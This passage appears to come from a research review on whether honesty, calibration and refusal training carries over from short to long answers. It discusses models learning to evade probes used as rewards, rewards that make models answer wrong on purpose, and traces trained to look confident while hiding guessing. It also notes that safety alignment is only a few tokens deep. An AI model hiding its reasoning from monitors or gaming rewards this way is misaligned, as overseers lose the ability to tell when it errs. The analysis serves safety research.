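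Even so, the probe trained on short text carried over to long answers better than abstention did. In UNCLE, about a third or less of the gain in admitting ignorance carried over to paragraphs. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model writing a paragraph often has some internal sign of error that training on short answers doesn't teach it to express.

### Which tokens should a probe use?

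Many probes for short answers use the activations at one fixed position, such as the last token. This makes sense when the whole answer is a single claim. In a long answer, the signs of an error may be hundreds of tokens before that position.

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) compared two fixed-position probes with detectors that use every token, on three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each detector separately on each dataset, so their results show whether the methods work on long text, not whether a probe trained on short text does. The fixed-position probes had AUCs of 0.87–0.93 on TriviaQA but only 0.61–0.75 on LongFact. The best every-token detector converts each token's activations into 256 features, then keeps each feature's highest value across the answer. Its AUCs were 0.92–0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.75–0.86 on LongFact.

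A probe design that works on short answers can therefore do badly on long ones even when it is trained on long ones, though using the whole text recovers some of the loss. But the LongFact labels are weak. GPT-5 mini judged each long answer as a whole, using only its own knowledge. At the longer length setting, it marked only 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model's training answers (at most 1,000) as hallucinated. Answers averaging nearly 1,000 tokens probably contain errors more often than that, so the detectors may have learned to find badly wrong answers rather than individual false claims.

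### Do output probabilities reveal errors in long answers?

One result seems to contradict the success of the probes. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, report that a model's "internal states" can't reliably separate true claims from false ones in long answers. They took 223 true and 223 false claims from Llama 3 8B's answers to LongFact prompts and scored them by averaging the probability or entropy over all tokens, over only the least certain ones, or over only those belonging to entities. None of these scores was reliably better than guessing.

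However, they use "internal states" to mean the probabilities the model assigns to its next token, not the activations inside it. They argue that these probabilities reflect confidence in the wording as well as in the fact. For example, a model may be certain of the city but unsure whether to write "was born in" or "came from". When they trained a small neural network on Llama's activations, it classified 74.4% of LongFact claims correctly, averaged over true and false claims.

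This agrees with Obeso and colleagues' result. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to classifying about 77% correctly. The two studies do disagree about output probabilities. By the same conversion, an AUC of 0.76 for perplexity would mean about 69% correct, well above chance. Obeso and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long, medical) |
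|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The difference may come from what each study scored. Obeso and colleagues scored each entity by its least certain token in the original text, whereas Qin and colleagues had the model split its answer into separate claims and scored those. Obeso and colleagues also counted an entity as hallucinated when the search found too little information about it, while Qin and colleagues counted only claims that the search results contradicted. Obscure names are likely to be hard to find online and improbable as text, which would make perplexity look more useful in Obeso and colleagues' study.

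Both studies support using activations for long answers. Entropy was slightly better than the linear probe on TriviaQA, so a developer who tested only short answers might choose entropy and then find it worked much worse on long ones. The probe also kept its accuracy on medical prompts it was not trained on.

### How a steering vector works

A probe finds a direction in the activations that goes with a behaviour, and a steering vector pushes the activations along such a direction. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) finds the direction from pairs of examples. Each pair has the same question but opposite answers, for example one that agrees with the user's opinion and one that doesn't. A researcher runs the model on both versions, records the activations at the answer, subtracts one list from the other and averages the differences over all $N$ pairs:

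$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the list of activations for the answer that shows the behaviour and $h_i^{-}$ is the list for the opposite answer. Suppose each list had only two numbers. One pair might be (3, 1) and (1, 2), which differ by (2, −1). Another might be (4, 5) and (2, 4), which differ by (2, 1). The mean difference is (2, 0), because the first number changes with the behaviour by 2 in both pairs, while the changes in the second depend on the question and cancel out.

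To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer for each token that the model writes:

$$h_t' = h_t + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the behaviour more common and a negative one less common. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the best single vector, by average squared distance, for moving the activations of the opposite answers towards those that show the behaviour. The proof concerns only activations, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will write what the researcher wants.

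### From two-option questions to free text

Researchers often build and test steering vectors on questions with two possible answers, because they can measure the probability of each. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tests whether vectors chosen this way also work in free text. It covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), refusal and hallucination.

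For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering most changed the probability of the two options. Raj then chose the strongest effect that kept losses on three general knowledge and reasoning tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. With the vector then fixed, steering moved the average probability on new two-option questions by 12.4 points in the intended direction, compared with 12.5 on the questions used to choose it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

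For the free-text test, each model answered 24 prompts per behaviour, using the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, without being told which replies were steered.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
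| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering increased and reduced sycophancy as intended. Steering in either direction reduced refusal, though steering towards it did so only slightly. Hallucination rose with steering in either direction, even when the aim was to make answers more accurate.

Some steered free-text replies from Llama 3.1 8B were also still going after 4,096 tokens, a failure that a two-option question can't show. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered the model against refusal and on 5 of 24 when steering it towards hallucination. The ratings in the table exclude these prompts for that model, so they understate the harm.

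Hallucination may have risen under both signs because steering damaged the model generally. The same settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 10.2 points on average, even though they had passed the three tests used to choose them. Raj tested random vectors only on two-option questions. Testing them in free text would show whether any vector of that size causes more errors.

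### Behaviour, metric or prompt?

Im and Li found that mean-difference vectors also worked in open-ended answers. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards and away from seven behaviours, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. For all seven, the rating was higher when the model was steered towards the behaviour than when it was steered away. The difference was 0.4 points for refusal, and ranged from 0.22 for coordinating with other AI systems to 2.66 for choosing one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

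This conflicts with Raj's results less than it seems to. Im and Li's score compares positive with negative steering and leaves out the unsteered model. By that measure, Raj's refusal vector also worked, with a difference of $2.51 - 2.25 = 0.26$. That is 6.5% of Raj's scale, while 0.4 is 4.4% of Im and Li's scale. The choice of metric therefore explains the apparent disagreement on refusal. It can't explain Raj's near-zero difference for hallucination, but Im and Li didn't test that behaviour.

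Their two-option results may also explain why steering towards refusal backfired. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured refusing, adding the vector lowered the probability of refusing by 33.5 points. A vector that moves the activations of compliant answers towards refusal can push activations too far if the model was already about to refuse. Raj's models had a fairly high refusal score before steering, so this could have happened often.

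The training examples also differed. Im and Li built new vectors for the open-ended test from full written answers, but Raj kept the vectors and settings chosen on two-option questions. Im and Li's result therefore supports method transfer, while Raj's is closer to a test of behaviour transfer.

Even vectors built from free text can weaken on a new task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing-style traits from answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and applied them while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person and organising text under headers transferred poorly on both models, while a tweet-like style became stronger on both. Some of these changes may come from the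 scoring, because one model rated the short answers from 0 to 100 and another rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. That difference could shift the scores of all traits, but it doesn't easily explain why some rose and others fell.

The wording of the training prompts seems to matter less than the behaviour being steered, at least on two-option questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for Llama 2 7B from seven types of prompt and tested them on 36 sets of these questions. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions across examples.

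The type of behaviour also best explains Raj's contrast between sycophancy and hallucination. The hallucination vectors carried over to new subjects. On two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they worked as intended in seven of eight cases. They failed only when the model had to write its own answer. Agreement with a user runs through a whole reply, so the same push at every token can strengthen it. Hallucination varies from claim to claim, and a constant push can't supply a date that the model doesn't know. Subbiah and colleagues found a similar pattern in writing style. Traits that affect the whole text, such as a formal tone, were among the easiest to steer, while those that matter only in certain places, such as rhyme, were among the hardest.

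This explanation needs more testing, because Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and one automatic judge, and didn't check the judge's ratings against people's. A stronger experiment would ask the same questions in both formats and compare vectors built from letter choices with vectors built from full answers.

### Using probes as training signals

Since a probe can flag errors one token at a time, it could provide the reward for training on long answers, where fact-checking is expensive. In the clearest test so far, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on long answers by Gemma 3 12B, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. When a probe flags a claim as a likely hallucination, a separate prompt has Gemma keep, retract or correct it. Other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction solves the problem, and reinforcement learning uses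 these estimates to reward Gemma. Scoring a correction with a probe cost about one-ninetieth as much as having Gemini check it.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this came from using the probes while the model was writing. The model made fewer errors after corrections were inserted into its text, which accounted for 35 points. The corrections themselves accounted for another 13, and the trained model making fewer errors in the first place accounted for only 10. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so training wasn't needed for much of the benefit.

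The training rewarded corrections of single claims rather than whole answers, so the 10-point improvement still suggests that practice on a narrow task can help with long writing when the claims come from the model's own long answers. It doesn't show that a probe trained on short answers could provide the reward.

If the reward comes from a probe on the model's own activations, the model can also learn to raise its reward by changing those activations without changing its behaviour. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by computing the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model could still learn to write false corrections that the frozen copy's probe accepts.

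The training method affects this risk. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that probes stayed more useful when their scores were used to choose between pairs of answers than when the scores were part of the training loss, in which case the model partly evaded the probes. New probes trained afterwards detected toxicity accurately, so the activations still contained the information. However, a false date is harder to recognise from the text alone than toxicity is. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) extends this approach to honesty and compares frozen probes with probes updated during training.

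A probe built on short answers would make the problem worse, because training would favour the errors it misses. Even Obeso and colleagues' linear probe, which they trained on both short and long answers, missed a larger share of the errors in long ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of true entities, it caught 76% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA but only 59% of the false entities on LongFact. A probe trained only on short answers would probably miss even more of the errors in long answers.

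Developers can avoid this by labelling some long answers, and they may not need many. Obeso and colleagues used 2,000 long answers for each of three other models and reached AUCs of 0.87–0.90 with a stronger type of probe that also adjusts the model's weights. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained its reward probe for a different task, scoring answers against written criteria, on 450 answers labelled for about $2.43. Fact-checking with web searches costs more, but a developer needs it only for the probe's training examples and for a sample of the trained model's long answers. The sample is needed because the probe's score could fall without the model making fewer errors.

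## What changes when a model reasons at length before it answers?

Training for honesty usually acts on the text that a user reads, but a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace first. If a user asks for Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth, the model may propose 1951 in the trace, write down a detail that doesn't fit, settle on 1955 and give only that year as its answer. The trace may contain dozens of claims, some of them false, even though the answer contains only one.

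### What the reward can't see

GRPO and similar methods usually score only the final answer, then apply the same advantage to every token, including those in the reasoning trace. Training therefore reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer and discourages good reasoning that ends in a slip. These errors should partly cancel out over many questions, because good reasoning leads to correct answers more often, but we can't tell from a single reward which step helped.

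Scoring the reasoning trace directly is difficult because statements in it aren't commitments. This is probably why checking whole traces worsened results on LongFact in the experiments with MiMo and Qwen3. A long trace also gives a model more chances to build on an early mistake and to correct it.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Qwen3 models have a switch that turns the trace on or off, so researchers can compare the two conditions without changing the weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, did this on two sets of fairly easy short questions (NQ-Open and SciQ), on the much harder SimpleQA, and on 250 LongFact prompts. They then trained the reasoning version in three ways. The results for Qwen3 8B were:

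| Version | NQ-Open | SciQ | SimpleQA | LongFact F1 | Claims per long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 22.7% | 55.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 | 19 |
| With reasoning | 34.1% | 67.1% | 4.5% | 81.1 | 16 |
| Reasoning, after SFT | 34.4% | 68.2% | 4.4% | 85.0 | 13 |
| Reasoning, after KTO | 35.5% | 69.3% | 4.7% | 80.7 | 15 |
| Reasoning, after MR-ALIGN | 37.3% | 70.7% | 5.1% | 83.3 | 19 |

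Before any of this training, reasoning added more than 11 points to Qwen3 8B's scores on the two easier tests, NQ-Open and SciQ, but almost nothing on SimpleQA or LongFact. The large gains may be partly specific to this model. Without reasoning, it did worse than the smaller Qwen3 4B, which scored 27.8% on NQ-Open and 67.8% on SciQ. The larger model is unlikely to know less, so something else, perhaps how it phrased its direct answers, probably lowered its scores. For the 4B model, reasoning added only 2.1 points on NQ-Open and 0.6 on SciQ, and lowered the LongFact score by 0.7.

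SimpleQA scores didn't improve because a model with 8 billion parameters never learned most of the answers, and reasoning can't supply missing facts. Reasoning helps when the model has partly learned a fact, because it lets the model recall several candidates and compare them.

LongFact is different because the model chooses what to say and already gets most of it right. In a trace of a few hundred words, the model can check one date closely but not 16 claims, and it may use the trace to plan the answer instead. Qwen3 8B's answers also became shorter with reasoning, so their precision may have risen slightly while recall fell, which the F1 score might not show.

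### Facts that get lost on the way to the answer

The MR-ALIGN study also counted how often the correct answer appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the final answer. With Qwen3 8B, this happened on 9.9% of NQ-Open questions and 14.1% of SciQ questions. On SimpleQA the figure was 5.2%, more than the share of questions the model answered correctly. The count relies on matching text, so a trace that lists five possible years may include the right one by luck. Even so, it suggests that some errors occur because the model recalls the right fact while reasoning but leaves it out of the final answer.

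To train against this, the researchers sampled answers to NQ-Open and SciQ questions with reasoning on and off. They labeled a reasoning trace good if the model was right only with reasoning, and bad if it was right only without it. After filtering, they had 4,830 good traces and 2,143 bad ones, so in this set reasoning had corrected a little over twice as many answers as it had made wrong.

Language models then labelled each segment of the traces with one or two of 15 kinds of step, such as retrieval, backtracking or self-verification. From these labels the researchers estimated how often one kind of step follows another. Each segment gets the weight

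$$w = \text{clip}\left(\frac{P_{\text{group}}(\text{this step} \mid \text{previous step})}{P_{\text{all}}(\text{this step} \mid \text{previous step})},\ \frac{1}{e},\ e\right)$$

where $P_{\text{group}}$ is the probability among good traces if the trace is good and among bad traces if it is bad, $P_{\text{all}}$ is the probability among all traces, and clip keeps the weight between about 0.37 and 2.72. If retrieval follows backtracking in 30% of cases in good traces and 20% overall, such a segment in a good trace counts 1.5 times as much as usual. Training then uses KTO, the method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, with these weights applied to the trace.

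On NQ-Open, accuracy rose by 3.2 points and the share of lost answers fell from 9.9% to 7.2%. If correct final answers also appear in the trace, adding accuracy to the share of lost answers gives how often the correct answer came up at all. That total hardly changed, from 44.0% to 44.5%, but the model kept the correct answer more often once it had come up, in 84% of cases compared with 78% before. Wang, Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that their method doesn't extend what the model knows.

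All the training questions were short, so the LongFact results test whether the trained behaviour carries over to long answers. MR-ALIGN raised the score by 2.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 1.3 for Qwen3 4B and 9.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These results are more encouraging than those for abstention, but the special weighting may not have caused the gains. Plain SFT on the same data raised Qwen3 8B's score by 3.8 points, with shorter answers. It also raised the distilled model's score by 7.2 points, apparently mainly because that model began to write 16 claims per answer instead of 5.

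### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers, and the usual reward treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. A model therefore gains by guessing, however small its chance of being right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that this reward trains models to be good at taking tests rather than honest about what they know.

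Nothing in such a reward discourages overconfidence either. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems with this reward, then had them state their confidence on three other tests: GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Calibration error rose on all three for both models. The results for the 30B model were:

| Test | Accuracy before | Calibration error before | Accuracy after | Calibration error after |
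|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 54.0% | 24.8% | 59.9% | 40.0% |
| TriviaQA | 52.6% | 29.8% | 57.4% | 41.8% |
| SimpleQA | 3.6% | 88.7% | 5.1% | 94.2% |

The trained model's average confidence works out to about 99% or more on every test, even where only 5% of its answers were correct. This estimate adds the model's calibration error to its accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

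The effect varies between models. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on maths with a reward for correctness alone, its accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, rose from 29.1% to 36.1%. Its calibration error fell by almost the same amount, from 63.2% to 56.0%, so its average confidence stayed at about 92%.

Reasoning before answering doesn't always make a model overconfident. Wu and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from 2025, on SimpleQA with and without reasoning. As with Qwen3 8B, reasoning barely changed accuracy, which went from 29.9% to 30.8%, but calibration error fell from 31.8% to 20.0%. Reasoning that fails to recover a fact can still lower the model's confidence in its answer, unless the model was trained to ignore such failures.

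### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can have the model state its confidence after each answer and make the reward depend on it. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result:

$$r = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being correct:

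| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

Honest confidence earns the most. For any chance $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$p(2c - c^2) - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest when $c = p$. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and the log rule behind LoVeC's confidence scores is another. The best possible average, $p^2$, also rises with $p$, so the model still gains by finding better answers.

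That second property depends on how much weight the reward gives to the confidence term. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that if a developer doubles this weight, a model with less than a 50% chance of being correct gets more reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0% confidence. For example, a model with a 30% chance averages −0.12 if it tries its best and reports 30%, but gets 0 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports 0%.

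The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B with both versions of the reward. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the ordinary version gave accuracies of 38–51% across three levels of difficulty, close to the 39–53% from rewarding correctness alone. With the doubled term, accuracy fell to almost zero. The researchers also tested questions about supplied documents, some of which they had removed. There, rewarding correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on the easy questions and 21% on the hard ones, and the doubled term reduced these to 53% and 10%. The doubled term did no harm on an easier set of maths problems, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

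Even a reward that gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly can reduce accuracy. Another reward in the comparison, a hybrid of the Brier and log rules, has this property but still cut accuracy on DeepMath by about 13–20 points. Tan and colleagues used models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and short answers, and they tested each model on the kind of question it was trained on. Their results help in choosing a reward but don't show whether calibration carries over to larger models, longer answers or other kinds of questions.

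### Does calibration carry over to other questions?

Wu and colleagues derived the RLCR reward in a different way. They imagined users who each want an answer only if its chance of being correct is above some threshold. For each user, the model scores 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Abstaining scores just enough to be the better choice when the chance of being correct is below the user's threshold. Averaging these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the RLCR formula.

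They first tried the more direct approach of writing the threshold into the prompt and training the model to abstain below it. This failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too much even when told that mistakes carried no penalty. Having the model output a number and having software compare it with the user's threshold worked much better.

Wu et al. and Finlay et al. both trained their models only on maths, then tested them on SimpleQA. The table gives calibration error before and after training. "Critic" means the confidence score comes from the reward-predicting network used in an older reinforcement learning method.

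| Method and model | Maths, before | Maths, after | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, Qwen3 4B | 63.2% | 17.7% | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Critic, Qwen3 4B | 63.2% | 6.1% | 82.1% | 66.5% |
| RLCR, 7B | 20.8% | 9.2% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
| RLCR, 30B | 13.7% | 2.9% | 88.7% | 43.7% |
| CALIBER, 7B | 20.8% | 2.8% | 72.0% | 29.6% |
| CALIBER, 30B | 13.7% | 2.2% | 88.7% | 39.9% |

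Every method reduced calibration error on SimpleQA, so part of the behaviour transfers from maths to factual questions. But the models remained far too confident. With the Brier reward, Qwen3 4B's average stated confidence was roughly 52%, but only 5.8% of its answers were correct. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration error as on par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two larger models from 2025. The error matched Gemini's 45.1% but was higher than Grok-4's 30.7% and GPT-5's 9.8%.

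The method that does best on the training task can transfer worse than another. Of the two Qwen3 methods, the critic had the lower error on maths, but its transfer ratio was about 0.27, compared with 0.80 for the Brier reward. The critic learned to predict success at maths, and much of what it learned may not apply to trivia. A model that states its confidence in words seems to have learned something more general.

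CALIBER trains models to state their confidence twice, before the reasoning trace and after the answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds six times. Training moves the first estimate towards 75% in all eight attempts, because nothing yet distinguishes the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. It moves the second towards 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model's calibration error on maths fell slightly, from 2.8% to 2.4%, so tests on maths alone would have favoured the swap. But on SimpleQA the error rose from 29.6% to 52.9%.

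The gap between maths and SimpleQA is probably a little too large, because Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its calibration on the same maths questions they report results on. Their 7B and 30B models also have different architectures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Models that have never said "30%"

Calibration transfers poorly partly because reasoning models rarely express low confidence to begin with. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to maths problems from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. RLCR therefore had few low scores to reinforce, and mostly shifted Qwen3 8B's stated confidence between a few high values. Between an easier and a harder maths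 test, the model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of SFT before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence it states in each answer with a target halfway between its success rate on the question and that answer's score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The researchers balance the examples so that every level of confidence appears equally often. They train the model on the confidence scores for all its answers, but on the reasoning from only the correct ones.

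| Qwen3 8B | Calibration error on maths | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 46.9% |
| Correctness reward only | 31.5% | 51.5% |
| RLCR | 14.5% | 31.2% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6% | 18.2% |

The other tests were eight sets of questions on general knowledge, reading and reasoning. CalibSFT also helped four other reinforcement learning methods, but it could not replace them. After CalibSFT alone, the chance that a correct answer outside maths had a higher score than a wrong one fell from 65.7% to 61.2%. Adding RLCR raised it to 71.3%. The model needed CalibSFT to use the whole scale, and it needed RLCR to score correct answers above wrong ones more often.

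### From one confidence score to many

The answers in these tests were numbers, letters or a few words. Wu and colleagues came closer to long answers by having Qwen3 4B write maths solutions in steps, with a confidence score for each step. They had no labels for the steps during training, so they combined the scores into one and compared it with whether the final answer was correct.

Multiplying the step scores to score a whole solution leaves each step overconfident. Ten steps at 80% confidence multiply to 11%, which may suit a solution that is probably wrong, even though no single step has a low score. If the lowest step score is used instead, the model has to give at least one step a low score for the solution to get one. On BeyondAIME, the chance that a correct step scored higher than a wrong one rose from 61.7% to 74.1% with multiplication and to 78.8% with the lowest score.

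This works because one bad step usually ruins a maths solution, so the final result is evidence about the steps, but a biography has no final result. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a different kind of agreement, between the confidence a model states for each sentence and how consistently it makes the same statement across several samples. They also give extra weight to good answers when the model accurately predicts how well its stated confidence matches that consistency. They report that the behaviour carried over from one training dataset to ten tasks. But like Tian and colleagues' consistency check, this reward can't catch a false date that the model repeats every time.

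### Exploring in the trace, committing in the answer

For a long answer, a reasoning model can also write down everything it can recall, mark the parts in which it has low confidence, and leave those out of the text that users read. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, call this calibration-aware generation.

The researchers had models reason about and answer 5,000 questions that call for long explanations. A fact-checker with web search scored each step of the reasoning trace by the share of its claims that the search results supported, and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer, keeping what came from reliable steps and removing or softening the rest. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. The researchers used supervised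 fine-tuning (SFT) to train each model to write the trace, the labels and the rewritten answer. For smaller models, they added a second stage in which a stronger model guided the smaller model's own attempts token by token.

Five tests of long answers measured the result, including biographies. The score combines precision with recall, like F1@K, and the table gives its average.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
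|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Abstaining from doubtful answers | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same score | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Calibration-aware SFT | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Calibration-aware SFT and guidance | 66.1 | 70.6 | not reported | not reported |

The first stage helped Qwen3 14B about twice as much as Qwen3 4B, which suggests that the larger model was better at judging its own steps. The gains were largest on biographies, at 11.2 points for Qwen3 14B and 12.9 for Llama.

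Abstention scores poorly, partly because the metric gives a declined answer zero no matter how little the model knew, and partly because declining leaves out claims the model did know.

The comparison doesn't show how much the reliability labels contribute, because GPT-5 improved the training answers and the reinforcement learning models had no such help. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the same rewritten answers without labels in its trace. If that model did nearly as well, the benefit would come from imitating more careful answers rather than from judging each step.

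Even if the labels work, this is a different kind of honesty from the one UNCLE measures. The model's uncertainty about Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth appears only in the trace, and the biography may leave the year out. A user who never sees the trace gets fewer false claims but may not learn which facts the model was uncertain about.

### Should training act on the trace?

MR-ALIGN and calibration-aware generation both train the text of the reasoning trace, while RLCR and CALIBER score only the answer and the stated confidence. The argument for training the trace is that a reward on the final answer is the same for a lucky guess as for sound recall. However, a model can change what it writes in the trace without changing how it arrives at its answer.

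Suppose a grader takes points off for every false or doubtful statement in a reasoning trace. One trace says "I don't remember the year, so I'll guess 1951", and another says only "He was born in 1951." Both end in the same wrong answer, but only the first shows that the model is guessing. If the grader penalises that admission, training favours the second trace. After enough training, the traces may look confident and tidy while the model guesses as often as before. Developers could then no longer use the traces to tell when the model is guessing. Training against a probe carries a similar danger. The problem matters more when the hidden reasoning concerns harm rather than a date.

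The MR-ALIGN results include a small example of a misleading score. After SFT, the share of SimpleQA questions on which Qwen3 8B had a correct answer in its reasoning trace but not in its reply fell from 5.2% to 4.0%. This was partly because the trace contained a correct answer less often, on 8.4% of questions instead of 9.8%. The model did keep a larger share of those correct answers in its reply, 52% compared with 46%, but its overall accuracy fell slightly, from 4.5% to 4.4%.

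The risk depends on what the training rewards. Calibration-aware generation leaves false steps in the trace and teaches the model to label them, so it doesn't directly reward hiding them. MR-ALIGN favours patterns of reasoning rather than particular statements, but it made Qwen3 8B's traces shorter, with less of the self-evaluation that might reveal doubt to a reader. Rewarding an honest confidence score after the answer is the simplest way to avoid the problem, because the training penalises only a dishonest score, not anything in the trace.

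Researchers could test whether a trained trace still guides the answer by editing the trace. In a model trained by Luo and colleagues' method, they could change the label on a true step from reliable to unreliable and let the model continue. If the answer then leaves out the fact in that step, the labels affect what the answer includes. Otherwise, something the trace doesn't show determines whether the fact is included.

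## Do refusals and resistance to flattery learned in short exchanges hold in long ones?

Like factual honesty, refusals of harmful requests and resistance to sycophancy are easiest to check in short exchanges. A grader can usually recognise a refusal from its first few words, and can test for sycophancy by adding a user's wrong guess to a question with a known answer. But in ordinary use, a model has to stay safe throughout a long answer and stick to a correct answer throughout a long conversation.

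### How much of an answer does safety training change?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had been through pretraining only. They took harmful answers to 330 test requests and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token:

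$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and the sum covers every possible next token $v$. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when both models make the same predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5% while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence there is about 2. If the probabilities later in the answer are 60% and 40% for one model and 55% and 45% for the other, it is about 0.005.

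For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The trained Llama also began 96.1% of its replies to the test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

So few words are enough because text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with one of five refusal phrases, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2–16% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1–14% for Gemma. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how it begins. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ with $n$ tokens is

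$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, \dots, h_n \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose a model begins its answer with a particular token 50% of the time and, once it has, produces the rest of the answer 80% of the time. The whole answer then has a probability of 40%. If training cuts the first probability to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.08%. But if the answer does begin with that token, the rest still follows 80% of the time.

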